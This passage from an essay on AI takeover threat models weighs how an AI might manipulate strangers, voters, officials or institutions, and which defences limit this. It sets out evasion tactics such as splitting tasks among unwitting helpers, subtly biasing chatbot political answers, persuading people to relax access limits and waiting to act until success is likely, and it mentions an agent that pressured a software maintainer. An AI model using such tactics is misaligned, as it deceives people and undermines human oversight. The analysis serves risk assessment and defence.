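A manipulator needs different things depending on whether it wants help from strangers, a change in public opinion, one official's cooperation or lasting influence over an institution. The table compares the four goals. Its entries are judgements based on evidence in earlier sections, not measurements.

| Goal | Hit rate or effect | Feedback | Secrecy | Duration | Do limits on prediction block it? |
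|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money or help from some of many strangers | Very low, perhaps 0.01% | Fast and plentiful | Each victim must stay unaware until the payment or task is done | Minutes to months | No |
| A shift in mass opinion | An average effect of a few percentage points in a close contest, far more for a radical change | Surveys within days, but a poor guide to later behaviour | Little for the message, more for who is behind it | Until a vote, or years | No, but fading and opposition might |
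| One named official's cooperation | High, with one particular person | A few conversations | The official must not report the approach | Minutes for one act, months for a relationship | Partly: success is uncertain but possible |
| Covert influence over an institution | High at each step, unless other people will do instead | Slow and ambiguous | Nearly complete, for many people | Years | Largely, for precise control; less for loose influence |

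#### Money or help from strangers

The claim that an AI could get a few people out of many to help it is the easiest to defend against the unpredictability objection, because fraudsters already do this with much less than superhuman ability. With a hit rate of 0.01%, an AI that contacted a million people would find about 100 helpers, and it wouldn't matter which people they were.

Keeping those helpers is harder than finding them, because large numbers make it easy to find somebody who will help but also make it likely that somebody will report it. Suppose each of the 100 has an independent 1% chance of going to the police in any month. The chance that nobody does so is about 37% in the first month, but only about one in 170,000 over a year. With five helpers, the chance of a year without a report would be 55%.

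However, a report may reveal very little. The unwitting helper in the Missouri house fraud could presumably have told the police little about the criminals. An AI could give each helper a small task with an innocent explanation, such as renting a server for a new company. Police might then keep finding individual helpers for years without learning what connects them.

Achieving this goal would also give an AI much less than control of the world. Criminal groups have taken billions of dollars from strangers without taking over governments. Karnofsky's argument depends on the money and helpers leading to something else, such as a secure place for the AI to run more copies of itself.

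#### Mass opinion

Persuading a population requires predicting only average effects, which models can forecast fairly well, and a small average effect can decide a close election. A candidate who is behind by 48% to 52% could win by converting slightly more than two voters in every 100. But if one conversation in 20 changes a vote, this would take conversations with more than 40% of all voters.

*Don't Panic Yet*, a Knight First Amendment Institute paper on AI in the 2024 elections, argues that people have exaggerated AI's effect on elections. Among its reasons are that the right audience is hard to reach, microtargeting is weak, and personal and economic circumstances influence votes more than any message does. Models have improved since 2024, but most of these reasons concern voters, so they would still apply to a better model.

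A chatbot that people already use every day would reach them more easily. If its developer, or the AI itself, slightly changed how it answered political questions, it could influence millions of people who never agreed to hear a campaign. It could also repeat the message for months, so it would matter less that the message's effect fades. Many users would see similar answers and might notice the bias by comparing them, but a small political bias would be harder to notice than the constant compliments that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

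Bostrom mentions a much more ambitious possibility, in which a country with a huge technological lead uses an extremely effective propaganda campaign to persuade most people in other countries to disarm. Nothing in the persuasion experiments comes close to this.

#### One named official

If an AI has only one chance to manipulate someone, its success depends on how likely that person is to comply, which nobody can measure in advance. Uncertainty about people therefore becomes an obstacle, especially if a refusal would expose the plan.

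How hard it is to manipulate someone depends on the request. A clerk who receives a familiar-looking invoice on the expected day will probably pay it, because paying invoices is the clerk's job. The manipulator needs to know how the office works, but little about the clerk's personality. No ordinary routine makes it look normal to ask a general to hand over control of weapons, and what the general knows about the job would be a reason to refuse.

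An AI might also influence an official by becoming a trusted adviser. A system that drafts an official's briefings every day sees how the official responds and decides what to mention, so it has the repeated feedback and the control over information that helped in the laboratory. Like the prosecutor in the model of Bayesian persuasion, it could influence decisions without saying anything false. But the official might have other advisers, and would sometimes see the results of following bad advice.

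Karnofsky's list also includes blackmail and promises. These can work on people whom no argument would persuade, and they depend more on having a useful secret or an attractive offer than on predicting people accurately. But a threat immediately reveals hostile intent, so blackmail can fail badly if the target would rather confess than comply.

#### An institution, for years

Limits on prediction obstruct the goal of covertly controlling an institution for years more than they obstruct any other goal. It comes closest to the precise, long-term control that Heninger and Johnson thought chaos might make more difficult, and a plan's chance of success falls quickly when it needs many particular people to comply in turn.

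The manipulation also has to stay hidden over time. If the risk of discovery is 2% each month, the chance of staying hidden for five years is about 30%. If the monthly risk is 5%, that chance is under 5%. For a 90% chance, the monthly risk would have to be below about 0.18%. These figures hold only if the risk stays constant, and an AI that became responsible for the institution's security might be able to reduce it.

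A manipulator could avoid much of the forecasting by responding to each staff change or vote after it happens. However, it needs to tell whether its actions are helping, and feedback from institutions is slow and confusing. If a ministry adopts a policy two years after the AI began to promote it, the AI may not know whether it caused the decision.

An AI might also gain influence without manipulating anyone. Karnofsky expects companies to give AIs important roles because doing so is profitable. An institution that lets software make most of its decisions has openly handed over power, and its staff may later find that they can't manage without the software. This is a serious risk, but we can learn little about its likelihood from evidence about persuasion.

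### Defences

People and institutions can make manipulation harder without predicting it. Many of the methods already exist because human fraudsters and spies also manipulate people. Barak and Edelman consider this an advantage, since better security would be useful even if no AI ever turned hostile.

#### Verification

A buyer can catch even a very convincing fraudulent email by phoning the title company on a number from an old letter, because this check relies on information the fraudster doesn't control. Such checks work well for payments, identities and computer code. They work less well if the attacker also controls the phone line or can imitate the company's staff.

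Barak and Edelman argue more generally that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so a weaker system can often supervise a stronger one. But some advice is hard to check. They imagine an AI that runs a company and chooses a strategy whose only justification is an enormous tree of possible moves and replies. The directors could not evaluate the strategy without trusting the AI. They could insist on plans with a clear explanation, but this would put the company at a disadvantage if the unexplained plans were better and competitors followed them.

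#### Shared authority

An organisation can require two people to approve a large payment. If a manipulator has an independent 30% chance of deceiving each person, it will deceive both only 9% of the time. But people's decisions are rarely independent. If the second person signs 80% of the requests that the first has approved, the chance of getting both approvals rises to 24%.

For similar reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people should approve every action an AI takes. They expect that reviewers will end up approving actions without scrutiny, or that organizations using them will lose to competitors that don't. They prefer methods borrowed from engineering and computer security. Under the principle of least privilege, a system has access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it automatically when it crosses a safety limit, and auditors examine it before and during use.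 Designers can also make actions reversible, as the Oregon city's bank transfer turned out to be. A persuader gains much less from deceiving someone who has little authority, or whose mistake a colleague can undo the next day.

These measures restrict what an AI can do, whatever its goals. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that such control is enough without alignment, which means giving AI systems goals compatible with human ones. Long-running manipulation could weaken control, because people decide how much access a system has and the system might persuade them to relax the restrictions. Requiring approval from people who never talk to the system would make this harder, though the system might still influence them through colleagues.

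#### Warnings

The phishing trials and the sponsored-books experiment give little reason to rely on short lessons and general warnings. A pause at the right moment may help more, as the payment page did in the dark patterns trial.

Failed attempts can also serve as warnings. The case of the agent that pressed the software maintainer showed researchers and the public a kind of behaviour they could then look for. Karnofsky expects some such warnings before any takeover but doubts they would be enough. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go quickly from grumbling to fighting once they think they might win. AIs waiting for an opportunity might behave well until it came.

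#### Rival persuaders

In a public debate, opponents can use AI to answer a misleading argument. This should limit the average effect of political persuasion, since each side will copy methods that work for the other. But two equally skilled persuaders could offset each other's influence without helping people find the truth, especially since false claims seem to persuade about as well as accurate ones. Opponents also can't answer arguments made in private conversations they don't know about.

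Karnofsky considers a similar idea, that many companies and governments with their own AIs would keep each other in check. He replies that this fails if the AIs have more in common with each other than with people and are willing to cooperate. But if the systems have different goals, or some of them are loyal to their users, people could use them to detect manipulation.

It is also uncertain how long people would contribute anything useful to such a contest. According to the Substack essay, teams of a person and a chess program once beat the strongest programs playing alone, but the human partner became useless around 2013. If persuasion follows the same course, people will rely on their own AI's judgement to decide whether to believe someone else's AI.

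#### Public learning

People become harder to fool once a trick is well known. Few recipients now believe an email from a Nigerian prince, for example. But people can only learn this way if victims discover that they were tricked, so such learning should work best against frauds that end in an obvious loss and worst against an adviser who leaves out information.

Manipulators learn too, and reported losses to internet crime in the United States are still rising despite decades of publicity about fraud. An AI that can produce a new story for every target might stay ahead of public warnings about particular stories. General habits, such as never paying in response to an unexpected message, remain useful for longer because they don't depend on recognising the story.

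### From possible to likely

If the unpredictability objection were right, the chance of a takeover by manipulation would be close to zero. Answering it removes that reason to think the chance is low, but doesn't show that the chance is high. The AI would still have to seek control, reach people with enough power to hand over, get past the defences, and keep what it gained after people discovered what had happened.

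Even a very large advantage in intelligence might not supply all this. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be to people what people are to mice. Davis asks what would happen if it were more like an elephant to a mouse. Elephants have much bigger brains than mice but don't rule them. Unlike mice, people can discuss a threat and organise against it, though some might side with the AI.

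Multiplying the probabilities of many necessary steps can make almost any event look unlikely, which can mislead when there are several routes to the same result. If an AI fails to persuade one company to host it, it may try another. With a 1% chance of success each time, 100 independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. But if each failure also had a 10% chance of alerting people who could stop all further attempts, the chance would fall to about 9%. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether people would notice a failed attempt and respond quickly enough.

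An AI could avoid that danger by acting only when it expected to succeed, as Bostrom and Karnofsky imagine. But it would give up most of the trial and error that lets fraudsters and advertisers manage without prediction, so it would need a much better model of the people it planned to manipulate. It might practice persuasion through ordinary work, such as selling insurance or negotiating contracts, without alarming anyone. But those skills might not help it win over a guard who has been told to expect manipulation, and it could find out only by making an attempt that might expose it.
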